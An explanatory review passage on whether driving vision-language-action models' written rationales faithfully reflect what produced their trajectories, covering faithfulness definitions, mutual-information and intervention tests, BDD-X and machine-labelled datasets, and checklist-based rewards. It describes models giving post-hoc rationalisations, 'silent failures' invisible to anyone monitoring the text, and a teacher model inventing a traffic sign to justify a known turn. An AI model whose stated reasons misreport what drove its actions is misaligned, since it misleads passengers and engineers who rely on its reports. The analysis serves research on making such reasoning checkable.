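# Faithfulness of natural-language explanations produced by driving models

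## What makes a driving model's explanation faithful?

A vision-language-action model for driving (a driving VLA) takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. It outputs both text and a trajectory, the sequence of positions the model plans for the car over the next few seconds. Older automated cars use separate software for perception, prediction and planning. Later models go directly from images to a planned path and produce no text. Driving VLAs keep that direct approach and add language. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, a language model writes a short causal account of the scene, and a separate decoder generates the trajectory.

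A rationale is any text in which a driving model describes what the car is doing or explains why. It may be a running commentary, an answer to a question, or a chain-of-thought, which the model generates before the trajectory, so that the trajectory may depend on it. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, define an explanation broadly, as intelligible information that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. This definition does not require that the stated reason actually produced the outcome. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually produced the trajectory. A rationale that justifies a trajectory with reasons that did not produce it is a post-hoc rationalisation.

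A driving model may output the sentence "slow down for the pedestrian" as its car approaches a zebra crossing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a very similar sentence as a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. The usual evaluations check neither claim. They compare the text with reference answers and the trajectory with a recorded drive, so a model can score well on both even if its text and trajectory are unrelated.

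### Four properties of one sentence

Plausibility, grounding, text-action consistency and causal faithfulness are easy to confuse because they mostly occur together in ordinary traffic. For example, if a car slows near a pedestrian and the explanation mentions both the pedestrian and the slowing, nothing seems odd to the passenger. Less ordinary cases are needed to distinguish the four properties.

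Plausibility is the degree to which a rationale convinces a human reader. Suppose a car passes a school at the end of the school day and its dashboard displays "slow down for the pedestrian." Nobody is in the road, the car holds its speed, and the text never reached the part of the model that plans the path. A passenger who is looking at the display rather than the road still finds the sentence reasonable.

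A rationale is grounded when it agrees with the scene. For example, a model might say it is braking for a pedestrian when the pedestrian is on a footbridge above the road. The rationale is grounded because the pedestrian is there, but no reader would accept her as a reason to brake, the car does not brake, and the text did not influence the trajectory.

Text-action consistency is agreement between the manoeuvre described in the text and the manoeuvre in the trajectory. An explanation can meet this standard and still give the wrong reason for the manoeuvre. For example, on an empty motorway, a model might output "slowing down for a pedestrian" along with a trajectory that does slow down. The text matches the trajectory, but there is no pedestrian. The car was already losing speed, and the model continued that motion.

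Causal faithfulness concerns whether an explanation correctly states what caused the trajectory. Suppose the model mistakes a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster for a person, slows for that reason, and outputs "slowing for a pedestrian." The explanation is wrong about the scene and absurd to the passenger, but it accurately states why the car slowed, and an engineer could use it to find the fault. Text-action consistency also holds, as it seemingly must whenever an explanation is causally faithful, because an accurate account of why a car slows has to describe the car as slowing.

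An explanation can influence the trajectory without being consistent with it. If the decoder had learned to drift left whenever the word "pedestrian" appeared in its input, deleting the sentence containing that word would remove the drift. The sentence would then be a cause of the trajectory even though it described the trajectory wrongly. Showing that an explanation influences the trajectory is therefore not enough to show that it is faithful.

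### Convincing readers and reflecting the model

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on language systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They give the example of a system whose developers add a component that generates explanations and train it on explanations written by people. This training teaches the component to produce plausible text but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful.

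*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to driving. It defines a "faithfulness gap" as the difference between a model's stated rationale and what determined the motion, and attributes the gap to training labels constructed after the fact.

Jacovi and Goldberg are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

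Two of their recommendations apply directly to driving. First, they recommend keeping human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Second, they recommend treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. A chain-of-thought can look interpretable by design because the text comes before the trajectory, but that order does not establish that the trajectory depends on the text.

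Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation in words simplifies what the model computed, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. They propose assessing degrees of faithfulness instead, by model and task and by region of the input space. Evidence from language models supports this approach, since *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that the extent of post-hoc reasoning varied considerably between tasks. A driving model's text could likewise be reasonably faithful about its lane changes but much less so about its braking.

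### Reasoning that improves the driving

Developers often defend rationales by arguing that models that produce them drive better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action.

Functional reasoning is comparatively easy to measure. A common metric is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points on the model's trajectory and a human driver's. This is a form of open-loop testing, which scores single predictions on recorded data. Closed-loop testing lets the model drive in a simulator, where its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

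Learning to write about pedestrians may improve the visual features that a model's trajectory decoder also uses, so a better score does not show that the decoder used the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some designs generate text and trajectory from shared visual features without making either explicitly depend on the other. The reason is that long text is too slow for real-time driving. A faster model of this kind may keep the gain in performance, but its explanations may no longer be faithful.

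Foutter and colleagues saw a related pattern when they compared a driving VLA before and after post-training with reinforcement learning, which follows an initial stage of imitating examples. Trajectories often improved where the text had stayed the same or become worse. The poster case is the opposite, with a faithful rationale but poor driving.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes whether each fact a model states about a scene is right, used and helpful. A fact is right if it matches a label computed from the map and the surrounding road users. It is used if the car's path differs from the path it would have taken without the fact, and it is helpful if the driving score then rises by more than it does under control conditions. A statement such as "There is a pedestrian ahead" can be right without being used or helpful.

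### Faithfulness as mediation

Foutter and colleagues give a formal definition in which the text must be the route by which the scene affects the trajectory. They divide the rationale into three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃). For the zebra crossing these might be "a pedestrian is on the crossing", "the pedestrian has priority" and "slow down, keep lane". Write o for the observation and a for the trajectory. In an ordinary driving VLA, every stage can draw on the images as well as on the text so far. In the faithful ideal, each stage depends only on the one before it:

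p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The definition then requires that when an experimenter overwrites a stage, the trajectory follows from the new text and its consequences. There must be no other channel through which the images could restore the original plan. In their example, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a trajectory that turns right.

This definition is strict. If someone overwrites "slow down" with "keep speed", a fully faithful model must plan to keep its speed even though its cameras show the pedestrian. Designers have good safety reasons to leave a direct route from camera to trajectory, but each such route makes the model less faithful by this definition. The text would also have to contain everything the decoder needs, including the curve of the road, which "slow down, keep lane" leaves out. The definition is therefore more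 useful as one end of a scale than as a threshold.

Overwriting text during training is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check for consistency instead. They compare five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. A rationale fails if any pair is inconsistent. They prove that a faithful model passes all five checks. Intuitively, if the trajectory always follows whatever manoeuvre the text contains, it also follows the one the model wrote, so a mismatch shows that something other than the text influenced the trajectory.

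Passing the checks does not prove faithfulness. For example, a model's camera features might directly trigger braking for a pedestrian while a separate text generator describes the same pedestrian. The description is right, the justification follows from it, the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the car slows. All five pairs agree, but the car would have slowed in the same way without the text.

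The proof that consistency is necessary also assumes that each stage preserves the meaning of the stage before, which the overwriting test does not establish. A decoder that received only the text, but had learned to turn "slow down" into acceleration, would base its output entirely on the text and still fail the consistency check. The model that slowed for the poster would fail on the first pair, although its rationale correctly identified why it slowed.

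### Faithfulness as mutual information

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea and defines faithfulness as the degree to which the rationale represents the causal factors that determine the trajectory. It divides this into three measures.

Entity fidelity measures grounding. It is the number of entities that the text and the scene share, divided by the number that appear in the text or are relevant in the scene. If the text mentions a pedestrian and a car ahead, and the scene contains a pedestrian and a cyclist, the score is one third. Action fidelity measures text-action consistency. A stated stop counts as a match if the planned speed ends below 0.5 metres per second, and a stated turn counts if the path shifts more than one metre to the correct side.

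The remaining measure compares the model's outputs before and after a change to the camera image. If the trajectory changes and the text does not, this is a silent failure, because anyone monitoring the text would miss the change in behaviour. If both change, Mayumu and colleagues classify the response as faithful, even if the change in the text does not match the change in the trajectory.

They then add a condition from information theory. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a rationale R, a trajectory T and a scene X, the conditional form is

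I(R; T | X) = Σ p(x, r, t) · log [ p(r, t | x) / ( p(r | x) · p(t | x) ) ]

and it is zero exactly when, for any given scene, knowing the text does not help to predict the trajectory. According to Mayumu and colleagues, a perfectly faithful model has a value close to zero, because the scene then accounts for both outputs and the text is no after-the-fact justification of the trajectory.

The condition fails to serve its intended purpose because a rationale with no influence on the trajectory also satisfies it. Suppose the model runs many times on one scene with different random seeds, which can produce different text for the same images. There are two possible texts, "slow down" and "keep speed", and two matching trajectories. Each text and each trajectory occurs in half the runs, except where the table shows the same text in every run.

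| How the model works | I(R; T \| X) | Does overwriting the text change the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory vary independently of each other | 0 bits | No |
| Text varies between runs and the trajectory follows it | 1 bit | Yes |
| Text is the same in every run and the trajectory follows it | 0 bits | Yes |
| Model picks a trajectory, then writes text to match | 1 bit | No |

A rationale that has no effect on the model's output gets a perfect score of zero, while a model that follows its own varying text gets the maximum of one bit and fails. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses the same two cases, independence and full coupling, to explain what mutual information measures, and adds that mutual information is also zero whenever the output never varies.

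*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes a general problem that includes the case of identical text in every run. When one variable is a copy of another, conditioning on the original makes the conditional mutual information between the copy and what comes next zero, even if the copy strongly influences what comes next. If the scene fully determines the text, the formula will therefore return zero even if the text is the only thing steering the car.

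Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by contrast, want the mutual information to be above zero. They study monitors, programs that read a language model's chain-of-thought for signs of what its output will be. They prove that a monitor can gain something from the text beyond what the prompt already reveals only if the mutual information is positive, though a positive value does not guarantee a gain.

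If a rationale met Mayumu and colleagues' condition, an ideal observer who already had the camera images would learn nothing from it about the coming trajectory. Anwar and colleagues also state that a positive value does not establish faithfulness, since text written after the fact to match an output produces one too. Neither a zero nor a positive value identifies what caused the trajectory.

### What an intervention can establish

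Mutual information fails here because it measures association. Over a thousand recorded drives, sentences about pedestrians will occur together with braking trajectories because pedestrians cause both. In the standard comparison, a barometer's needle falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, and pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the theories of causation that Judea Pearl and James Woodward built on this idea. In Pearl's notation, P(T | do(R = r)) is the distribution of trajectories when an experimenter sets the text to r. Janzing and colleagues point out that this distribution matches the ordinary P(T | r) only when the association comes from direct influence, with no common cause.

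A text intervention tests whether the explanation from a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model affects its trajectory. The experimenter replaces "slow down for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear, keep speed", holds the images, motion history and random seed fixed, and generates the trajectory again. The pedestrian is still in the images, so her presence can't explain any difference between the two trajectories. But the decoder may react to any change in wording, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

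A scene intervention changes the camera input, for example by erasing a pedestrian, and has the model produce new text and a new trajectory. This shows whether each output responds to the pedestrian, but not whether the text affects the trajectory, because both outputs may respond to the pedestrian separately.

Even a well-controlled text intervention can give ambiguous results. If the trajectory changes, the decoder may be responding only to the manoeuvre in the text ("slow down") and ignoring the reason ("for the pedestrian"). If the trajectory stays the same, the text may have no influence, or the images alone may be enough to produce the braking. The edit itself may also be at fault. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten changes to a language model's chain-of-thought had effects close to zero, while replacements generated by the model itself had much larger effects. The handwritten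 sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overrode them.

The result of an intervention also does not reveal how the model is built. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence of the rationale on the trajectory in Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, and concluded that current driving VLAs produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues did find an influence in the same model, and they describe its trajectory decoder as taking the generated reasoning as an input. In an experiment of this kind, a connection in the design that training has left almost unused would look the same as no connection.

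## What do models learn from explanations written by people?

Driving models learn to write rationales by imitating examples, which in the early datasets came from people watching videos of other people driving. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known collection, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, or more than 77 hours of driving. Most of the footage shows city traffic, by day and by night. Each video has three or four actions, each with a description and a reason, for a total of over 26,000 pairs.

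### How annotators wrote BDD-X

Kim and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. Each worker watched a video, imagining they were a driving instructor, and marked when each action began and ended. In separate boxes, they wrote what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

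The workers had not driven the cars and had no access to the drivers, so Kim and colleagues call the labels post-hoc rationalisations. They defend the labels by arguing that the visible evidence is often enough. A compulsory right-turn sign, for example, explains why a driver turned right, whatever the driver was thinking.

That defence works well for signs and traffic lights, but less well when a driver slows down on an empty street to look for a house number. The video doesn't show the reason, and the worker still has to write one.

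Workers could also pause, rewind and fast-forward the video. A worker explaining why a car slows at ten seconds may already know that a child steps out at fourteen seconds, which the driver didn't know when the car slowed.

To check the quality of the labels, Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos and compared the answers using CIDEr, a score that counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to unusual ones. Where the two workers had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97.49 against each other, compared with 28.39 for reasons picked at random. This gap indicates that the workers were responding to the same events.

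Kim and colleagues also compared reasons for 165 stretches of video where both workers had described the action in identical words. The two workers' reasons scored 200.72 against each other. When one reason came from a different video with the same action, the score was 136.72, about two-thirds as high. Someone who knows only that a car stopped can reasonably guess "because the light is red". Much of what people write as a reason can be predicted from the action, and a model can learn that part without using the rest of the scene.

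The vocabulary is also uneven. In the reasons, "traffic" and its variants occur 7,486 times, "light" 6,116 times and "clear" 3,660 times, while "pedestrian" occurs 649 times. A model that imitates this text gets much more practice with red lights and clear roads than with pedestrians.

The imagined driving instructor also affects the text. In their 2021 survey of explanations in driving, Omeiza and colleagues point out that a lay passenger may be satisfied with a simple explanation, while an engineer wants technical detail about how the model works internally. BDD-X contains only simple explanations, so an engineer who reads a model's rationale to find a fault is reading a style meant for a learner driver.

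### Drivers and players who explain their own actions

One way around the observer problem is to have drivers explain their own actions. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) had an experienced driving instructor think aloud while driving a research car around London. Learners and advanced drivers use this technique, called commentary driving, to improve their awareness of the road. The researchers analysed three one-hour videos containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

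The instructor usually said what he had seen, then what he planned to do, and sometimes which road rule applied. After the manoeuvre, he made general remarks about the surroundings. He also talked about options he had rejected, for example by saying what would have happened if he had tried to go round a bus. BDD-X annotators were not asked for plans or rejected alternatives, though both help to show how a decision was made.

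His commentary is still an imperfect record. He selected the observations that seemed most relevant and sometimes stated his plan during or after the manoeuvre. The study also covers only one driver, who had been trained to talk this way.

Omeiza and colleagues then used the London data to build a system whose explanations again come from an observer. They trained a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of explicit conditions, to predict the car's action from an annotated scene. The explanation lists the conditions that most influenced the tree's prediction. This explains the prediction well, but the researchers designed the tree to learn the car's behaviour from outside, so the tree need not use the same conditions as the software that plans the car's path.

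For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected reasons from people playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud into a microphone. Software transcribed the speech, and players could correct the transcript immediately or at the end while watching a replay. In early trials, players often repeated a move for the same reason, so the researchers added a button for reusing the last explanation. Sixty players produced over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons, in sessions of about 36 minutes.

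These players explained their own moves within seconds of making them, but Ehsan and colleagues used their explanations to train a network that generates explanations for a computer agent's moves. The network takes the game state and the agent's latest move, and produces a sentence that a person might have said after making that move.

Ehsan and colleagues made two versions of the network, one that receives only a seven-by-seven grid around the frog and another that receives the whole board. They had found that a simple learning agent plays well with a limited view. If such an agent hops to the left, the whole-board version can explain the hop by mentioning a log that the agent never observed. Users preferred the whole-board explanations, which were longer and seemed to show more foresight. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and define a rationale as a justification based on how a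 human would think, which does not necessarily reveal how the agent decided.

A driver's commentary is therefore a first-person account only of that driver's own driving. A model that learns to reproduce the London instructor's commentary learns how the instructor explains his driving.

### Questions, answers and machine-made labels

Writing reasons by hand is slow, and BDD-X is small by current standards. Later datasets changed the format and automated some of the work. LingoQA (2024) uses questions and answers about driving scenes, and *Alpamayo-R1* lists it among the datasets that used automated or partly automated methods to enrich their language. DriveLM (2024) links its questions in a graph that runs from perception through prediction to planning. At a zebra crossing, the linked questions might be what is ahead (a pedestrian), what she is likely to do (cross), and what the car should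 do (slow down).

This format lets a researcher check each answer separately, and if the last answer is wrong, the earlier ones may show where the error began. But a correct chain of answers describes good driving in that scene, and it describes the model's own driving only if the model uses those answers to plan its path.

NVIDIA's researchers, in *Alpamayo-R1*, criticise the existing reasoning datasets on three counts:

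- The text is often vague. A phrase such as "the ego vehicle should be cautious" does not commit the car to any manoeuvre. ("Ego vehicle" is the field's term for the car that the model drives.)
- The causes are often superficial, such as sunny weather or wide roads, which are present whether the car brakes or accelerates.
- Some labelling processes show the annotator the entire clip, so the reasons mention events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

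The Chain of Causation dataset is meant to correct these faults. Automatic labelling produces the text at scale, and people help maintain its quality. Each label must start from evidence in the scene, connect that evidence to a specific driving decision through a chain of causes, and agree with what the car did. The evidence should come from the history window, the stretch of video before the decision. "A pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing, so slow down and give way" would meet this standard if she stepped out before the decision, but "Be careful near the crossing" would not.

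Each training example contains, in order, camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning text from the labels and the recorded path for roughly the next six seconds. The model learns to predict the text and the path, each from everything before it. Some of the model's language comes from the earlier training of its underlying vision-language model on 24,700 driving-video examples, which included reasoning that NVIDIA had taken from DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model.

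Chain of Causation labels are more specific than BDD-X sentences and easier for an engineer to check. But in both, a human driver produces the path and somebody or something else supplies the reason for it.

### Whose reason is in the label?

Suppose a driver on a motorway slows down to take the next exit. An annotator watching the video notices brake lights ahead and writes "because the car in front is slowing". A model trained on this clip learns to slow down when it detects the lane markings for an exit, and to output the annotator's sentence. Its explanation matches the label perfectly but gives only the annotator's reason. The driver's reason was never recorded in the dataset, and the model's own reason is in its learned weights.

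The training objective permits this. Write o for the images and recent motion, r for the annotator's text and a for the human driver's path. For a model that outputs text and then a path, training by imitation amounts, in simplified form, to minimising

L = −log p(r | o) − log p(a | o, r)

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the annotator's words, and the second when it assigns high probability to the driver's path. The second term includes both the text and the images as inputs, so if the images predict the path well enough, the model can do well on this term while ignoring the text. Nothing in L compares the model's stated reason with whatever produced its path, so training does not correct a mismatch between them.

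The separation was stricter in BDD-X's original model. Kim and colleagues trained the part that controls the car first, froze it, and then trained the part that writes, so the text could not have changed the driving. They tried to connect the two by guiding the writing part towards the image regions that the controller used. In one of their examples, the controller was attending to a vehicle in front, and the guided versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. An unguided version did not attend to that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

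The labels still teach a model which features of a road people treat as reasons, and how to put them into words a passenger understands. They also teach ordinary connections between causes and manoeuvres, such as red lights and stopping. If a model happens to rely on the same connections when it plans a path, its explanations will accurately describe its planning, but the labels don't specifically train it to plan that way.

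### What the scores reward

Researchers usually evaluate a model's rationale by comparing it with one written by a person. The common measures come from machine translation and image captioning, and none of them takes the model's trajectory as an input. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the generated sentence also occur in the reference. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, and CIDEr gives extra weight to unusual phrases.

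Suppose that the reference is "the car slows because the light ahead is red", and that the model's planned path comes to a halt. Consider two possible outputs:

- "the car stops because the light ahead is red"
- "the car accelerates because the light ahead is red"

Each differs from the reference in one word, in the same place. Both match 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 sequences of four. BLEU-4 takes the fourth root of the product of these fractions, so both sentences score

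(8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

Only the first describes what the car is about to do. A model that copied the reference exactly would score 1.0, even if its path went straight through the junction at full speed.

Human ratings have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues asked three judges to rate explanations for 250 video clips, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges approved it. The unguided version, which they call the rationalisation model, scored 64.0%. A version they encouraged to attend to the same regions as the controller scored 66.0%, a difference of five clips. The version most closely connected to the controller, which reused the controller's attention directly, scored lowest at 62.4%, although it had beaten the unguided version on BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr.

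Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places that only might matter, such as a spot where there could be a stop sign, and that this confuses the part of the model that writes explanations. If so, following the controller's attention lowered the model's ratings.

Recent work often uses a large language model as the judge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, use one to compute what they call a causal-faithfulness score. The judge receives the camera frames, the car's speed and the rationale, and answers four yes-or-no questions: whether everything the rationale cites is visible, whether it contains anything invented, whether it names at least one concrete feature of the scene, and whether it contradicts itself. The score is the share of favourable answers.

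A judge of this kind would probably reject the sentence about accelerating at a red light, but it can't tell which of two sensible reasons fits the planned path, because it never receives the path. Suppose a van is standing in the lane some distance before the stop line at a red light. The judge would give full marks to both "The light is red, so stop at the line" and "a van is blocking the lane, so stop behind it", even if the path ends behind the van, twenty metres short of the line, and only the second reason fits.

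Huang and colleagues use a separate judge to compare the model's stated decision with the path the human driver took. A model that writes "stop" but then chooses to drive on therefore still passes if the human stopped.

They also compared both judges with human annotators on 200 rationales. The rank correlation was 0.78 on the four-question score, and the judge and the annotator agreed on the stated decision in 92% of cases. This is good evidence that the automatic judge can stand in for a human reader, though Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings as a test of faithfulness then also applies to the judge. The score measures grounding, specificity and coherence, which are useful properties, but its name is misleading.

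### Labelling with hindsight

BDD-X annotators could fast-forward the video, and NVIDIA's researchers objected to labels that mention future events. Huang and colleagues tested how much harm this hindsight does when the annotator is a model. Driving datasets now often get their reasoning text from a teacher, a large model whose output a smaller model learns to imitate. The people who prepare the data commonly give the teacher the path that the human driver later took, hoping it will explain the correct manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues suspected that the teacher would instead work backwards from the path, which they call trajectory anchoring bias.

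They chose 100 difficult scenes, 70 from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo and 30 from an internal collection. In every scene, it would have been wrong to predict that the car would keep the same speed and heading. The driver came to a stop in 55 scenes, braked hard in 30 and turned sharply in 15.

The teacher, a large vision-language model called Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, annotated every scene twice. Both times it received the same 12 camera frames, the same text about the car's motion and route, and the same instructions. The only difference was a block of text giving ten points of the recorded path over the next five seconds. Huang and colleagues asked the teacher to work out a decision from the scene rather than justify a known action. They also set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. Differences between the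 two annotations should therefore come from the path.

Two annotators independently rated all 200 texts from 0 to 2 on grounding, absence of invented content, specificity and causal coherence, producing 1,600 ratings. The annotators did not know the hypothesis, which version they were reading, or what the driver had done. They then compared the two texts for each scene side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie.

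Texts written with the path visible scored lower on all four qualities. The largest reported difference was in severe hallucinations, meaning invented objects, events, traffic controls or interactions that matter to the decision. Annotators reported severe hallucinations in 50.0% of their ratings when the teacher had the path and in 29.0% when it did not. In one case, the teacher explained a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. In 200 side-by-side judgements, annotators preferred the text written without the path 121 times and the text written with it 48 times, with 31 ties.

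The two versions differed only in the path, so the experiment supports the causal claim that hindsight made this teacher's reasons worse. Whether it also made them less faithful depends on what "faithful" means. Huang and colleagues measured how well the reasons fit the scene and hold together, not what led the teacher to its decision. Still, the invented sign looks like a clear case of post-hoc rationalisation. The teacher had been told that the car would turn, and it supplied a reason when none was visible.

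These results may not generalize, because only two people rated the output of a single teacher. The paper also states that the damage is greatest in causally difficult scenes, but all 100 scenes in this comparison were difficult, so the comparison can't test this. In ordinary traffic, a teacher given the outcome that a car stops at a visible red light can explain the stop without inventing anything.

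Even without hindsight, a very large model invented something consequential in 29.0% of the ratings, so removing the recorded path from the labelling process would not by itself make machine-written labels safe to learn from.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some indication of whether hindsight labels help planning. Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller model on the same 100,000 driving examples. One learned to output a path directly, and the other learned to write a reason first, using reasons from a teacher that had been given the correct action. On 2,000 unseen Waymo scenes, the average displacement error was higher with the reasons (2.257 metres) than without them (2.136 metres). This is weak evidence against reasons in general, because 6.8% of the annotations broke off before reaching their conclusion.

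### Hiding the path until the model has committed

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose first giving the model only the scene, so that it writes its reasoning and commits to a decision such as "decelerate to a stop, straight ahead" before it sees any paths. The model then receives six possible paths and has to pick the one that best carries out that decision. One of the six closely matches the human driver's path. In the test set, another always continues at the current velocity, and this is often the most tempting wrong answer.

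This format allows reinforcement learning with an automatic check on the answer. Using the right answer alone would reward lucky guesses, so the researchers added a checklist for each scene. A separate model writes six to ten criteria from the camera frames without access to the future path, and gives each a weight. A grader then reads the reasoning and marks which criteria it meets. The reward for one attempt is

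R = [1 if the chosen path is correct, otherwise 0] × (weight of criteria met ÷ total weight)

If the criteria have a total weight of 40 and the reasoning meets criteria worth 28, a correct choice scores 0.7 and a wrong one scores 0.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger of the two vision-language models the researchers trained this way, on 500 test scenes. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The two right-hand columns show the automatic judges' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

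| Order of events and training | Correct path chosen | Causal-faithfulness score | Stated decision matches human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths visible from the start, no training | 28.1% | – | – |
| Paths hidden until decision, no training | 56.6% | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| Hidden, rewarded for correct choice only | 76.4% | 0.442 | 0.462 |
| Hidden, rewarded for choice and checklist | 77.9% | 0.658 | 0.501 |
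| Hidden, imitating a larger model's answers | 84.1% | 0.934 | 0.627 |

Hiding the paths doubled the untrained model's accuracy, which supports the idea that visible answers distract it from the scene. In the third row, rewarding correct choices raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but barely changed the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning improved once the reward covered it directly.

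The highest reasoning score, in the last row, may be inflated because Qwen3-VL-8B had learned to imitate text by the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which also acted as judge. Huang and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with people's, but they pooled rationales from all their methods, so the comparison might not have revealed a preference for text in the judge's own style. Imitation also somewhat weakened Qwen3-VL-8B's general ability. Its average on 12 other visual tests fell from 54.8% to 51.8%, while the average for the version trained with the checklist reward rose slightly to 56.1%.

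On nuScenes, a public driving dataset not used in training, the reward with the checklist also raised accuracy, from 39.6% to 49.5%, and the reasoning score, from 0.522 to 0.636. But the grader reads only text, so if the model that wrote the criteria misread the scene, the grader will reward reasoning that repeats the mistake.

The table also shows that, with the checklist reward, the model chose the correct path in 77.9% of cases, but its stated decision matched that path's direction and speed in only about 50%. So in at least a quarter of cases, it seems to have picked the right path after stating a decision that did not match it, even though its instructions made the decision binding. Strict judging may explain part of this, since "slow down" and "stop" count as different decisions. With only six options, the right path may also be the closest match to a slightly wrong decision. But the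 model can still use the camera images when it chooses a path, so it could also be relying on them and disregarding what it wrote.

Huang and colleagues did not replace the written decision to test whether the model's choice of path would change with it. Their method also only chooses among ready-made paths, whereas a driving vision-language-action model has to generate its own, often with a separate decoder. Whether better reasons in the training text lead to better-founded paths depends on how the text reaches that decoder.

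## How can the text influence the driving in different model designs?

A written reason can change a car's path only if the part of the model that plans the path receives it in some form. In the original BDD-X model, information flowed only from the controller to the text generator, and Kim and colleagues froze the controller before they trained the generator. Later driving VLAs often generate the text before the path, but their planners usually have other information about the scene as well.

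### An explainer that reads the controller

Kim and colleagues' controller takes the four latest camera frames and converts them into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers describing each region. An attention layer gives every region i a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The controller then works from the weighted sum

y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ holds the numbers for region i. A region with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to y, so the weights show which parts of the image could have affected the driving at that moment.

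The researchers built three versions of the text generator. All three receive the controller's acceleration and change of course, but they get their image information differently:

- The strongly aligned version uses the controller's own weighted sums, so it has no image information that the controller's attention left out.
- The weakly aligned version computes its own attention weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
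- The rationalising baseline computes its own weights without any penalty.

The baseline is in much the same position as a BDD-X annotator, who knows that the car stopped and looks for a reason in the picture.

The penalty in the weakly aligned version becomes very large if the generator ignores a region on which the controller relied. But if the generator copies the controller's pattern with half its weight and puts the other half on regions the controller ignored, the penalty is only log 2, or about 0.69. The generator's sentence could then mention something that played no part in the driving.

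Kim and colleagues call the aligned versions introspective, meaning that their explanations draw on the system's internal state. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) disagree in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, describing text generators trained on BDD-X as surrogate models that are neither causal nor transparent. The aligned versions have better access to the controller than an outside observer would, but attention only limits the possible causes of its output. An earlier method that tested which attended regions affected a controller's output removed about 60% of the high-attention pixels. Kim and colleagues left that filtering for future work.

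Designing the controller to support good explanations affected its driving. Kim and colleagues added a training term that concentrates attention on fewer regions. At a strength of 100, the term raised the weakly aligned version's CIDEr score for explanations from 64.19 to 69.52, but it also raised the controller's mean acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. At a strength of 1,000, the error reached 5.02.

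### Language that reaches the planner only in training

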